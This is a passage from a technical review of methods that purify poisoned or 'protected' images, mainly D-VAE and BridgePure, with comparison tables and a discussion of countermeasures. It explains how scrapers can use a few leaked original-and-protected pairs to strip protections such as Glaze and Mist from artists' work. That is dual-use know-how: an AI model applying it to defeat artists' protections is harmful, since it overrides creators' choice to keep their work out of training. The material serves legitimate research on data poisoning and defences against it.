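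The other reason is that the rebuilt images are very close to their inputs. Branch and colleagues report an average PSNR above 40 decibels, or a typical error below 2.6 on the 0–255 scale. A purifier that reproduces a poisoned image this closely would also reproduce most of a perturbation of 8. Such accuracy from 576 bits is surprising, and the network has probably memorised part of its training pictures. Their largest model has 300 million parameters, while the whole CIFAR-10 training set contains about 154 million colour values. Memorising does little harm when 99% of the pictures are clean, but on a fully poisoned set it would preserve the poison.

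## Learning to undo an attack from original and attacked pairs

D-VAE trains only on poisoned images, so it has to infer which part of each picture the attacker added. BridgePure (Wang, Lu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) trains instead on leaked pairs of original and attacked pictures. A scraper can make these pairs by running a few unprotected pictures through a public protection tool, without knowing how the tool works.

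BridgePure uses the pairs to train a diffusion bridge, a generative model that turns attacked images back into their originals, and then runs it on the rest of the attacked dataset. When BridgePure had 4,000 pairs, a ResNet-18 trained on the purified images came within 1.1 percentage points of its accuracy when trained on clean data, for each of nine attacks on CIFAR-10.

### From the attacked image to the original

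AVATAR and similar purifiers add noise to the attacked image and then remove it with a denoiser that is normally trained only on ordinary pictures. A bridge starts from the attacked image itself, uses it as an input at every step, and learns what the attack changes from pairs of original and attacked images.

The method comes from Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Bridge Models*, who built it to translate one kind of image into another, such as a sketch of a handbag into a photograph of one. Let $x$ be the original image, $\tilde x$ the attacked one, $\epsilon$ Gaussian noise and $t$ a time between 0 and $T$. For the kind of noise schedule that BridgePure uses, a point on the bridge is

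$$x_t=\Big(1-\frac{t^2}{T^2}\Big)\,x+\frac{t^2}{T^2}\,\tilde x+t\sqrt{1-\frac{t^2}{T^2}}\;\epsilon .$$

At $t=0$ this is the original image and at $t=T$ it is the attacked image, both without noise. In between, it is a blend of the two plus noise, which is strongest where the blend is half and half.

Training and purification go as follows:

1. Pick a leaked pair and a random time, and compute $x_t$ from the formula.
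2. Give the network $x_t$, the attacked image and the time, and train it to predict the original. Repeat this for 100,000 training steps.
3. To purify a new image, place it at $t=T$ and move back to $t=0$ in 40 steps. At each step the network predicts the original, and the sampler uses that prediction to work out where the image should lie slightly earlier on the bridge.

In an example from Wang, Lu and colleagues, the white pixel that a one-pixel attack added to a horse's chest fades away over these steps. Unlike D-VAE, the procedure does not need labels.

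The network can't recover the original exactly, so its best prediction is the average of all originals that fit its inputs. Zhou and colleagues prove that a network trained this way can be used to run the process backwards. For availability attacks, the average is probably close to the true original, because a change of at most 8/255 leaves little doubt about what the original looked like. These attacks also work because their pattern is a simple shortcut that networks learn easily, which should make the pattern easier to learn from a few pairs.

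### Randomness and added noise

BridgePure has two settings that affect its results. One, called $s$, is the share of each sampling step in which the sampler adds fresh random noise. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 0 the same attacked image always gives the same output. When Zhou and colleagues generated pictures of handbags from sketches, $s=0$ gave blurry results, because a sketch fits many handbags and sampling without fresh noise produces something like their average. A value near 0.3 gave the best pictures.

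An attacked photograph has far fewer possible originals than a sketch does, so blur should be less of a problem in purification. Wang, Lu and colleagues found that more randomness slightly lowered accuracy against EM, LSP and OPS but raised it considerably against TAP, REM and AR. Ordinary noising and denoising already remove TAP and AR well, so the bridge's random steps may have some of the same effect.

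The other setting, $\beta$, is meant to prevent overfitting. Training draws 256 examples at each of its 100,000 steps, so with 500 pairs it uses each one about 51,000 times, and the network could memorise the pictures instead of learning what the attack does. To make this harder, BridgePure can multiply the pixel values of each attacked image by $\sqrt{1-\beta}$ and add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\beta}$, both in training and before purification.

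With $\beta=0.02$ and colour values scaled from -1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14. That is more than twice the largest change an 8/255 attack makes to any value, but less than half the noise that AVATAR adds. Adding the noise improved the results against TAP. It worsened them against EM and LSP, presumably because the bridge then had to reconstruct image detail that the noise had obscured.

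### How accuracy grows with the number of pairs

Wang, Lu and colleagues tested purification against the LSP attack with very few leaked pairs. On CIFAR-10, 100 pairs restored accuracy to 93%, compared with 13.85% without purification and a clean ceiling of 94.01%. CIFAR-100 needed more pairs, as accuracy reached 50% with 100 pairs and 69% with 200, against a ceiling of 74.27%.

They explain the difference by the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many, so each class gets fewer pairs. Simple arithmetic supports this, because LSP builds its noise around one template per class and a random sample of 100 pairs would miss about 37 of the 100 classes. A sample of 200 would miss about 13.

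TAP is harder to learn to undo than LSP and took thousands of pairs. This fits the earlier finding that TAP plants real features of a wrong class, which leaves no simple pattern to recognise. Even so, the number of pairs needed for either attack is small compared with the 10,000 clean images that JCDP used. The pairs also help much more than adding the same number of clean images to the training set.

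### When the leak covers only some classes

A scraper may care about only a few categories, or have clean images for only a few. Wang, Lu and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-100 protected with LSP by taking pairs from only 10 or 20 randomly chosen classes. With just five pairs per class, accuracy on those classes exceeded that of a classifier trained entirely on unprotected images, and more pairs raised it further.

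The purified classes probably score higher than they do with the original training images because their test images face fewer competing answers, not because purified images teach the classifier more. The other 80 or 90 classes keep at least part of their attack pattern, so the classifier learns to recognise them by it. Clean test images have no pattern, so the classifier tends to assign them to one of the purified classes. This raises the score for images that belong there, but many images from the other classes probably end up there too. The experiment does show that protecting a whole collection won't save a category once even a handful of its pairs has leaked.

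### Several attacks at once

A protection tool might choose at random among several attacks to try to keep a purifier from learning them all. Wang, Lu and colleagues applied one of five attacks (AR, EM, LSP, OPS or TAP) to each image. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after its training data was purified with a bridge trained on such a mixture.

| Dataset | Clean ceiling | No purification | 250 pairs | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
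|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.01 | 61.60 | 93.00 | 93.14 | 93.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.27 | 51.57 | 71.31 | 72.00 | 72.77 |

Mixing attacks protects the owner's images poorly even before purification. A classifier trained on the mixture reached 61.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas each of the five attacks alone kept accuracy below 24%. With 250 pairs, about 50 for each attack, the bridge then recovered most of the remaining lost accuracy.

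Even with this result, the bridge may have learned some of the five attacks better than others. A fifth of the images carry TAP, the hardest of the five for BridgePure. If the bridge left TAP largely in place but cleaned the other images, the classifier would still have about 32,000 usable images, enough for high accuracy. The mixture test therefore measures the damage that remains in the whole set and gives little evidence about any single attack.

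### Attacks that ignore the labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues also tested two versions of UC, the cluster-based attack, on Cars and Pets. Cars has 8,144 training photographs of nearly 200 kinds of car, and Pets has 3,680 photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog. One version, UC-CLIP, forms the clusters using CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Both versions may change each colour value by up to 16/255.

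| Dataset and attack | Clean ceiling | No purification | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, UC | 43.25 | 25.91 | 43.65 | 42.32 |
| Cars, UC-CLIP | 43.25 | 10.93 | 42.72 | 43.45 |
| Pets, UC | 49.56 | 20.91 | 50.03 | 49.27 |
| Pets, UC-CLIP | 49.56 | 24.07 | 50.70 | 49.75 |

Recovery looks complete in all four cases. Repeated runs differed by up to about three points, so the small differences between 500 pairs, 1,000 pairs and the ceiling are not meaningful.

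The leaks in this test are not small, however. On Pets, 500 pairs equal 14% of the protected set and 1,000 equal 27%. The clean images also came from the same test sets used to score the classifiers, a weakness shared by JCDP's main results. The effect is probably minor here, because a bridge's output stays close to its input, but separate images would have made the test more reliable.

BridgePure also restored much of the accuracy of SimCLR, a contrastive learning method, on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with any one of three attacks that can disrupt such learning.

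### Other attacks and other pictures

Wang, Lu and colleagues found that a bridge trained on pairs from one CIFAR attack was generally much less effective at purifying images that carried a different attack. A scraper who guesses wrong about which attack was used therefore loses most of the benefit.

Training on pairs from a different dataset than the one being purified is also a problem. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the bridge on 4,000 pairs from CIFAR-100 and used it to purify CIFAR-10, then did the reverse. The table gives accuracy before and after purification for seven of the nine attacks.

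| Attack | CIFAR-10, pairs from CIFAR-100 (clean ceiling 94.01%) | CIFAR-100, pairs from CIFAR-10 (clean ceiling 74.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| AR | 13.52 → 32.16 | 2.02 → 13.74 |
| REM | 20.96 → 30.22 | 7.07 → 15.89 |
| EM | 23.79 → 63.90 | 6.73 → 42.96 |
| NTGA | 12.87 → 65.94 | 1.51 → 28.91 |
| TAP | 9.51 → 78.18 | 3.59 → 41.75 |
| LSP | 13.85 → 90.26 | 2.56 → 54.33 |
| OPS | 13.67 → 93.43 | 12.18 → 58.18 |

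Only LSP and OPS transferred well, and only from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that these two attacks use more regular patterns than the others, and that the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 may cover more of what CIFAR-10 contains.

AVATAR, using a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 85% and 89% on EM, TAP, REM and AR. The bridge reached between 30% and 79% on the same four attacks and did better than AVATAR only on LSP, with 90.26% against 79.52%. The two experiments used different copies of the attacks, and AVATAR's model trained on more images, but the gaps on AR and REM are too large for these differences to matter much. A general denoiser is the safer choice for someone who has no original and attacked pairs from the right pictures.

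The test probably understates how well a bridge would transfer in practice, because it changes both the pictures and the perturbations. EM optimises its CIFAR-100 noise against a network trained on CIFAR-100, so that noise differs from the noise made for CIFAR-10. With a public tool that applies the same procedure to any picture, only the pictures would differ.

### How the experiments were set up

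The main results assume that the scraper found good settings. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang, Lu and colleagues tried two values of $s$ (0.33 and 0.8) and two of $\beta$ (0 and 0.02), and report the best of the four combinations for each attack. On the larger images they report the better of two. They present this as the worst-case damage from a leak, which is reasonable for an owner to know. A scraper would need some labelled clean images to choose settings this way, and should expect somewhat lower accuracy without them. The LSP test with few classes and the transfer test used fixed settings.

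A more important difference from real use is that, in the main CIFAR, ImageNet and face experiments, Wang, Lu and colleagues generated each attack on the protected images and the scraper's reference images together. Attacks such as EM and REM optimise the noise over a whole dataset, so running them separately on the two sets could produce different patterns. Generating the noise jointly guaranteed that the pairs matched the protected images, an advantage no real scraper would have.

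They acknowledged this and checked it with three attacks built only from the 40,000 protected images and then applied to the new ones. For EM they used one pattern per class, and for OPS the usual one pixel per class. For TAP they trained the network that guides the attack on the protected images, then used it to compute perturbations for the new images.

| Attack, built on the protected images alone | No purification | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 4,000 pairs |
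|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, EM with one pattern per class | 13.05 | 93.98 | 94.06 | 93.85 | 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10, OPS | 12.01 | 92.99 | 93.52 | 93.14 | 93.92 |
| CIFAR-10, TAP | 7.68 | 80.20 | 82.44 | 90.55 | 93.07 |
| CIFAR-100, EM with one pattern per class | 1.41 | 74.46 | 74.54 | 74.22 | 74.00 |
| CIFAR-100, OPS | 12.44 | 73.70 | 74.26 | 74.38 | 74.36 |
| CIFAR-100, TAP | 3.24 | 59.31 | 63.79 | 63.01 | 69.92 |

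The check supports the main claim for these attacks. With few pairs, TAP was harder to undo than in the joint setting, where 500 pairs had given 86.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the gap disappeared at 2,000 pairs. The EM and OPS results are weaker evidence because these attacks use a single pattern per class, which is the same on old and new images. The check leaves out REM and the form of EM that gives every image its own noise, where joint generation matters most. Those two would also be hard to offer as a tool for single pictures, since they need the whole dataset at once.

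### Other purifiers trained on pairs

*GLEAN* (Kim and Woo, 2024) learned to purify pictures from a protection tool's own output before BridgePure did. It trained a network on 100,000 pictures with and without Glaze, a tool that alters artists' work to stop image generators from learning their style. The network predicts the change that Glaze made, and GLEAN subtracts it from the picture. D-VAE's subtraction step uses the same idea, but GLEAN's network trains on the true change.

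Kim and Woo asked 20 volunteers to judge imitations by image generators trained on works by three historical artists. The volunteers preferred imitations based on GLEAN's output 36% to 43% of the time, compared with 9% to 20% for those based on the protected pictures and 41% to 51% for those based on the originals. GLEAN sometimes removed brushwork or wrinkles as if Glaze had added them. Kim and Woo trained GLEAN only on generated pictures, because Glaze could not run from a command line and they estimated that protecting a collection of real paintings would take four to seven months on one graphics card.

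*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) also ran public tools to produce examples. Its system first decides whether a picture carries a known protection, then estimates the perturbation. The system then subtracts that estimate from the image, as GLEAN does, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), which used the trained system. LightShed recognised 99.98% of the pictures protected by NightShade, a tool from the team behind Glaze, and flagged no unprotected ones. The detection step helps a scraper whose collection mixes protected and unprotected pictures.

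Foerster and colleagues report that a single model works across several protection tools. This is consistent with BridgePure's weak transfer between attacks, since a model trained on one tool may fail on others but, as BridgePure's own mixture test suggests, can cover many tools if it trains on examples from each.

Two related methods clean images for an already trained classifier. *ADBM* (Li et al., 2025) learns a bridge from adversarial images with added noise back to the clean ones, much as BridgePure does when $\beta$ is above zero. *FlowPure* (2025) trains on particular adversarial attacks and works best against those attacks. The version trained on one standard attack also worked well against another, so transfer between attacks isn't always as poor as in the BridgePure tests.

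### Who can get leaked pairs

The threat model fits a scraper facing a public tool such as Glaze, a free program that artists run on their own computers and that doesn't check who owns a picture.

Wang, Lu and colleagues trained bridges on only five or ten pairs of original and protected paintings by one artist, where the protection came from Glaze or a similar tool called Mist. They then used the bridges to clean 20 protected paintings. An image generator fine-tuned on the cleaned paintings no longer reproduced the tools' visible patterns. A bridge trained on Monet's paintings also cleaned the first artist's work.

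Someone whose data was poisoned by an unknown attacker can't run clean images through the attack to make training pairs, because the attacker has no reason to publish a tool and may have computed the noise against a private network. Trying published attacks one after another is unlikely to help, because a bridge trained on one attack transfers poorly to others on CIFAR.

A victim might still have pairs by accident, for instance from an older copy of some of the pictures that the attacker later altered. A victim with a few clean images could also make imitation pairs by taking the patterns that D-VAE extracts and adding them to those images, then train a bridge on the pairs. It is an open question whether such a bridge would clean the real poisoned images.

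### Countermeasures

Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest several ways to stop leaks, but have tested none of them. They say they have warned several providers of protection tools. They also know of no availability attack or copyright protection that resists purification with diffusion models, so redesigning the perturbation itself would require further research.

Most of their suggestions concern access to the tool. They advise providers not to distribute programs that run offline, because providers can't control how people use them. Providers could instead offer an online service that verifies users' identity and ownership, and keep a register in which each artist may protect work only in their own style. The Glaze Project already runs an invitation-only web version, WebGlaze, for human artists who don't use generative AI. But Wang, Lu and colleagues ran the downloadable version of Glaze on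 a laptop, so anyone can still produce pairs without an invitation.

Ownership checks would also be less effective than they seem. If a bridge trained on Monet's paintings can clean a living artist's work, a scraper doesn't need that artist's pictures and could register honestly with their own paintings.

Another suggestion is to give the tool secret parameters or random seeds, so that a scraper can't reproduce the exact protection. A secret shared by all users would help little, because anyone could run the tool to get pairs made with it. A separate secret for each user could work better, because the scraper's pairs would then show a different pattern from the owner's. The transfer results on AR, REM and EM suggest that this would help. Those on LSP and OPS suggest that it might not, because bridges trained on CIFAR-100 pairs removed both attacks from CIFAR-10 almost completely, although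 the class patterns were different. The secret would therefore have to change the kind of pattern, not only its details.

Wang, Lu and colleagues advise owners to leave as few unprotected pictures in circulation as possible. This is good advice, but it comes too late for anyone who has posted pictures for years. They also propose decoys, which are unprotected pictures altered to disrupt the training of a scraper's bridge, and a treatment applied before protection that would make a picture harder to purify. Computing that treatment would require tracing its effect through all 40 random steps of the sampler.

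## Accuracy recovered in side-by-side tests on CIFAR and ImageNet subsets

Papers that introduce a purifier nearly always report that it beats its rivals, so their figures can't simply be combined into a ranking. A ranking requires one team to run several purifiers on the same poisoned images and train the same classifier on each result. Yu, Wang and colleagues did this in 2024 when they introduced D-VAE, and Wang, Lu and colleagues did it in 2025 for BridgePure. Neither test includes ECLIPSE, and their results differ on whether D-VAE or AVATAR works better.

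### The 2025 test: nine attacks on CIFAR

Wang, Lu and colleagues protected 40,000 of the 50,000 training images in each CIFAR dataset, purified them and trained a ResNet-18 on the output for 120 epochs, or passes through the training set. They tested nine attacks and ran each evaluation five times. Earlier sections covered seven of the attacks. The other two are DC, which trains an autoencoder to produce the perturbations, and GUE, which treats the contest between attacker and classifier as a game.

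The table gives the mean restored accuracy over the nine attacks.

| Method | Clean data behind the CIFAR-10 result | CIFAR-10 (clean ceiling 94.0%) | CIFAR-100 (clean ceiling 74.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Adversarial training | none | 75.1 | 50.6 |
| D-VAE | none | 87.9 | 59.9 |
| JCDP | 10,000 images (the test set, without labels) | 87.6 | 65.1 |
| AVATAR | 50,000 images, including the originals of the protected ones | 89.2 | 63.3 |
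| BridgePure | 500 leaked pairs | 91.9 | 70.3 |
| BridgePure | 4,000 leaked pairs | 93.7 | 73.4 |

JCDP did poorly against OPS, the one-pixel attack, restoring accuracy to only 58.60% on CIFAR-10 and 39.10% on CIFAR-100. It beat AVATAR on each of the other eight attacks, by 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 to 6 on CIFAR-100, and its mean without OPS is 91.2% and 68.3%. JCDP is therefore the better choice if OPS can be ruled out. Otherwise AVATAR is safer, since its worst CIFAR-10 score was 87.87%.

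Adversarial training has the same weakness in a more extreme form, with 82% to 85% accuracy on eight attacks but 9.60% on OPS. The generative purifiers beat it on CIFAR-10 with two exceptions, both on REM, where D-VAE trailed it by 2.4 points and BridgePure with 500 pairs by 1.1.

BridgePure's lead depends on having enough pairs. With 500, it came within a point of the ceiling on seven CIFAR-10 attacks, but AVATAR and JCDP both did better on REM and TAP. They stayed ahead on TAP until BridgePure had 4,000 pairs. On CIFAR-100, JCDP also led on AR until BridgePure had that many. BridgePure performed similarly with other classifiers. With 1,000 pairs, its mean shortfall from the ceiling was 1.2 points for the ResNet-18 and between 0.8 and 1.4 for five other networks, two of them transformers.

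Small gaps in this test are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Standard deviations over the five runs were mostly below half a point, but the runs seem to repeat only the classifier's training. Against AR on CIFAR-10, BridgePure reached 93.86% with 500 pairs, 92.48% with 1,000 and 93.84% with 2,000. More pairs should not lower accuracy, so the dip at 1,000 probably comes from differences between trained purifiers. The 0.3-point gap between D-VAE and JCDP is well within that variation.

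The conditions weren't equal either, because JCDP, AVATAR and BridgePure had advantages that D-VAE lacked. JCDP's diffusion model was trained on data that included the test images, and AVATAR's on data that included the originals of the images it was cleaning. BridgePure was trained on image pairs made together with the protected images, and its results use the best of four settings for each attack.

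### The 2024 test and the simple defences

Yu, Wang and colleagues compared D-VAE with a wider range of defences that need little compute, using eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100. They trained the classifier for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-100, and reported accuracy after the final epoch.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 (clean ceiling 94.57%) | CIFAR-100 (clean ceiling 77.61%) |
|---|---|---|
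| None | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| Greyscale | 38.3 | 29.4 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 52.8 | 38.5 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 82.6 | 56.5 |
| Adversarial augmentation | 65.1 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial training | 74.7 | 51.3 |
| AVATAR | 84.7 | 57.0 |
| D-VAE | 90.0 | 66.2 |

Heavy JPEG compression is by far the strongest of the simple defences. AVATAR, which uses a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10, was only two points better on CIFAR-10 and half a point better on CIFAR-100, and JPEG beat it on OPS by 77.33% to 71.62%. These 2024 figures for AVATAR need a closer look, because Dolatabadi and colleagues had found JPEG 5 to 17 points behind AVATAR on every CIFAR-10 attack. If the 2024 figures were right, the diffusion model would hardly be worth running.

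Adversarial augmentation trains on whichever of several random distortions of an image the network finds hardest. Its mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.8% at the best epoch but 65.1% after the last, because the classifier began relying more on the shortcut again late in training. Picking the best epoch requires clean labelled images, which a victim may not have, so the last-epoch figure is the fairer one.

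Larger perturbations widened D-VAE's lead over AVATAR. D-VAE lost only 2.4 points, while AVATAR's mean accuracy over the same five attacks fell from 87.1% to 71.6%. AVATAR still reached 89.43% against TAP, but only 41.70% against LSP.

Yu, Wang and colleagues also tested sets in which only 20% to 80% of the images carried a perturbation. To find those images, they added D-VAE's estimated patterns to every image and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier then labelled the poisoned originals correctly but mostly failed on the clean ones. This method caught at least 99% of the poisoned images but also flagged many clean ones. When LSP had poisoned 20% of the set, fewer than half of the flagged images were poisoned. Purifying the flagged images gave 90.6% to 93.5% accuracy, compared with 83% to 86% for JPEG. The comparison doesn't include training on the unpurified set, which should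 give high accuracy when 80% of the images are clean.

### Why AVATAR and D-VAE change places

On CIFAR-10, D-VAE led AVATAR by 5.3 points in a 2024 test and trailed it by 1.3 in a 2025 test. Part of the change comes from the tests using different sets of attacks, so the table includes only the seven attacks common to both. It also includes the CIFAR-10 results that Dolatabadi and colleagues published for AVATAR on any of those seven.

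| Attack | AVATAR, its own paper | AVATAR, 2024 test | AVATAR, 2025 test | D-VAE, 2024 test (its own paper) | D-VAE, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTGA | 87.95 | 80.72 | 88.50 | 89.21 | 87.88 |
| EM | 90.95 | 89.54 | 88.46 | 91.42 | 88.75 |
| TAP | 90.71 | 89.13 | 90.76 | 90.48 | 83.22 |
| REM | 88.49 | 86.06 | 89.66 | 86.38 | 83.07 |
| LSP | 85.69 | 81.15 | 89.05 | 91.20 | 90.04 |
| AR | 91.57 | 89.64 | 91.41 | 91.77 | 90.22 |
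| OPS | – | 71.62 | 87.87 | 88.95 | 89.48 |
| Mean of seven | – | 84.0 | 89.4 | 89.9 | 87.5 |

Between the 2024 and 2025 tests, AVATAR gained 5.4 points, mostly on NTGA, LSP and OPS, while D-VAE lost 2.4. AVATAR's 2025 results are closer to those in its own paper than its 2024 results are. Over the six attacks that all three sources share, its mean was 89.2% in the paper, 89.6% in 2025 and 86.0% in 2024.

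The most likely cause is the software. Yu, Wang and colleagues found no official implementation of AVATAR and ran the version in a public benchmark. The diffusion model's training data can't explain the difference, since both tests used a model trained on clean CIFAR-10. Neither team reports the noising depth, but it was probably similar, since AVATAR applied to unpoisoned images gave 89.61% in the 2024 test, close to the 90.16% that Dolatabadi and colleagues measured at 100 steps. Some other detail of the sampler or the poisoned images must be responsible.

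Training for twice as many epochs doesn't explain AVATAR's gain either, because it gives a classifier more time to find any shortcut that purification left behind, which would lower accuracy. The longer training might explain some of D-VAE's loss. Wang, Lu and colleagues don't say whether they used accuracy from the last epoch or the best, but this can hardly matter for AVATAR, whose last and best epochs differed by at most 0.3 points in its own paper.

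D-VAE's drop in accuracy seems to come largely from the attacks. TAP accounts for over 40% of the drop, and the 2025 version of TAP was clearly stronger. An undefended classifier reached 9.51% accuracy on the 2025 images, compared with 25.44% on the 2024 ones. Poisons with the same name can differ greatly. In the 2024 test, greyscale restored accuracy against EM to only 19.50%, although Dolatabadi and colleagues had measured 92.09% for the same pairing. Yu, Wang and colleagues traced the discrepancy to their EM images, which they had made with the code released for REM.

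The reversal is larger on CIFAR-100, where D-VAE led by 9.2 points in 2024 and trailed by 3.4 in 2025. The ceiling fell by 3.3 points between the tests, which accounts for about half of D-VAE's drop. The ceiling perhaps fell because the 2025 classifier had 400 training images per class instead of 500. AVATAR's accuracy rose despite the lower ceiling, and its 2025 figures again match those in its own paper.

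The 2025 test deserves more weight in comparing AVATAR with D-VAE, because the researchers who ran it were promoting neither method. It puts AVATAR slightly ahead on CIFAR-10, but with a diffusion model that had already trained on the clean images. When Dolatabadi and colleagues switched to the public ImageNet model, they lost about 1.3 points on average over five attacks. Subtracting that from AVATAR's 2025 mean leaves it level with D-VAE, which uses no clean images.

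### Retests in newer attack papers

Researchers who propose a new attack usually also test existing defences against older attacks for comparison. They would like the defences to fail on the new attack but have little reason to favour one defence over another, so these comparisons are a useful check.

JCDP has the clearest retest. Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *DiffUE*, ran it on CIFAR-10, where it restored accuracy to 90.33% against EM, 89.57% against REM and 89.29% against SEM, a variant of EM built to withstand random noise. The 2025 test measured 90.69% for EM and 90.39% for REM, so two independent teams agree to within a point. Both teams' results are 2 to 3 points below the 93.1% and 92.2% in JCDP's own paper. JCDP reached only 33.97% against the new attack that *DiffUE* introduces, which alters the meaning of an image instead of adding pixel noise.

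The simple defences vary much more between teams:

- Greyscale gave Meerza and colleagues 83.23% on EM but 34.23% on SEM.
- Adversarial augmentation gave them 90.23% on EM, against the 67.11% that Yu, Wang and colleagues measured after the last epoch.
- JPEG gave them 45.22% on EM, against 85.61% in the 2024 test.

The JPEG gap is probably due to the quality setting. In the 2024 test, raising the quality from 10 to 70 cut the accuracy on EM to 42.23%, and people usually compress images at the higher qualities. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) tests qualities from 90 to 10 and finds that two attacks built on linearly separable noise resist compression especially well. This fits the result for LSP, where accuracy dropped from 79.91% to 42.11% when the quality rose only from 10 to 30.

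The results of filtering depend just as much on the method. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that removing the finest detail from images with a low-pass filter badly weakens older attacks, including LSP. Mean and Gaussian filters also smooth away fine detail, but when Meerza and colleagues tried them, accuracy on EM, REM and SEM stayed between 24% and 38%.

ECLIPSE has had less independent testing. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences, including ECLIPSE, against twelve earlier attacks. They conclude that ECLIPSE and simple compression can defeat attacks that use only one kind of perturbation, such as bounded pixel noise. They have an interest in showing that older attacks are weak, because they developed their own attack to get past such defences. The 2025 BridgePure test remains the best independent check on D-VAE,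 because D-VAE's scores on older attacks in *FUSE* repeat the published ones.

### ImageNet subsets

There is less evidence on larger images. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested four attacks on the first 100 classes of ImageNet, where training on clean data set a ceiling of 80.52% accuracy. The table omits eight baseline results for REM and LSP, for reasons explained below it.

| Attack | No defence | Greyscale | Adversarial training | JPEG | D-VAE |
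|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 1.08 | 14.02 | 56.74 | 72.44 | 74.80 |
| TAP | 12.56 | 33.66 | 55.36 | 73.24 | 76.56 |
| REM | 2.54 | – | – | – | 72.56 |
| LSP | 2.50 | – | – | – | 76.06 |

D-VAE's mean accuracy is 75.0%, about 5.5 points below the ceiling. The paper compares this with 64% for the best earlier defence, but the comparison is unreliable because somebody almost certainly copied the wrong rows. For REM and LSP, all eight ImageNet figures for greyscale, bit-depth reduction, JPEG and adversarial training match the CIFAR-100 figures for the same attacks to the second decimal. On EM and TAP, where the baselines look genuine, D-VAE leads JPEG by 2.4 and 3.3 points, rather than the 11 points in the paper's comparison.

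Adversarial augmentation is the only other defence with its own ImageNet figures for REM and LSP. At its best epoch it reached 62.30% on REM and 71.72% on LSP, 10 and 4 points below D-VAE.

Wang, Lu and colleagues tested BridgePure on a smaller subset, with 25,000 protected images in 100 classes. They compared it with DiffPure, which uses the same noising and denoising routine as AVATAR. DiffPure's diffusion model was trained on all of ImageNet, and they reported its best result from four noising depths. They ran the same comparison on photographs of 100 people from WebFace, with a diffusion model trained on other faces.

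| Images and attack | No defence | DiffPure | BridgePure, 500 pairs | BridgePure, 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean ceiling 66.18%), EM | 6.83 | 54.87 | 65.89 | 66.02 |
| ImageNet, LSP | 26.77 | 56.31 | 65.74 | 66.27 |
| ImageNet, TAP | 17.48 | 62.03 | 62.76 | 64.34 |
| WebFace (clean ceiling 87.84%), EM | 1.72 | 86.54 | 87.80 | 87.60 |
| WebFace, LSP | 2.33 | 78.01 | 87.80 | 87.64 |
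| WebFace, TAP | 3.24 | 79.59 | 82.48 | 87.46 |

BridgePure nearly reaches the ceiling on both datasets, and it again needs the most pairs against TAP. DiffPure leaves a gap of 4 to 11 points on ImageNet, even though its model had already been trained on the clean originals. On faces, DiffPure recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to EM but falls 8 to 10 points short on the other two attacks.

Results from the two ImageNet tests can't be ranked together because their ceilings differ by 14 points. This gap seems to come mainly from the number of training images. The 2025 classifier had 250 per class, whereas a full ImageNet class has up to 1,300. Yu, Wang and colleagues don't say how many images they used, but their ceiling is close to the 80.05% that Dolatabadi and colleagues reached on the same 100 classes.

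Subtracting each result from its own ceiling gives a better comparison, with D-VAE 5.5 points short and DiffPure 8.4, but the attacks also differed in strength. LSP left an undefended classifier at 2.50% accuracy in one test and 26.77% in the other. A classifier with few images per class may also suffer more when purification blurs them. Neither team ran both D-VAE and a diffusion purifier, so it is still unclear which is better on large images.

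### What clean data buys

In the 2025 CIFAR test, the amount of clean data a method used poorly predicted how much accuracy it recovered. On CIFAR-10, AVATAR's model used 50,000 clean images and ended 4.8 points below the ceiling, while D-VAE used none and ended 6.1 points below. JCDP used a fifth as many images as AVATAR and came within 2.8 points of the ceiling if OPS is excluded.

The kind of data matters far more, because leaked pairs of clean and poisoned images show how the images were altered. BridgePure's mean accuracy shortfall was 2.1 points with 500 pairs and 0.4 points with 4,000.

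The difference is clearer on CIFAR-100, where D-VAE fell 14.3 points short, AVATAR 11.0, and JCDP 6.0 without OPS, while BridgePure with 4,000 pairs fell only 0.9 short. The purifiers that work without pairs probably remove some of the fine detail that a classifier needs to tell 100 classes apart.

Wang, Lu and colleagues also compared BridgePure with simply adding labelled clean images to the protected training set. BridgePure used the same number of clean images to make pairs. Each figure in the table is the mean over the nine attacks.

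| Clean images | CIFAR-10, added to training | CIFAR-10, BridgePure | CIFAR-100, added to training | CIFAR-100, BridgePure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49.3 | 91.9 | 24.0 | 70.3 |
| 4,000 | 80.3 | 93.7 | 49.6 | 73.4 |

Adding 4,000 clean labelled images to the training set gives higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training, mostly because adversarial training fails on OPS, and it requires no special method. Its accuracy is still 7.6 points lower than that of D-VAE, which needs no clean images. A victim who has a few thousand clean images but no access to the attack would therefore do better to purify the training set than to add the images to it. A scraper who can run the protection tool gains more accuracy by turning 500 clean images into pairs of clean and protected versions than by adding 4,000 clean images to the training set.

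## Perturbations that survive purification

Every purifier handles some attacks badly, and a few attacks have defeated every generative purifier tried on them. Researchers have measured these failures but seldom tested what causes them, so most explanations are still conjecture.

### One altered pixel

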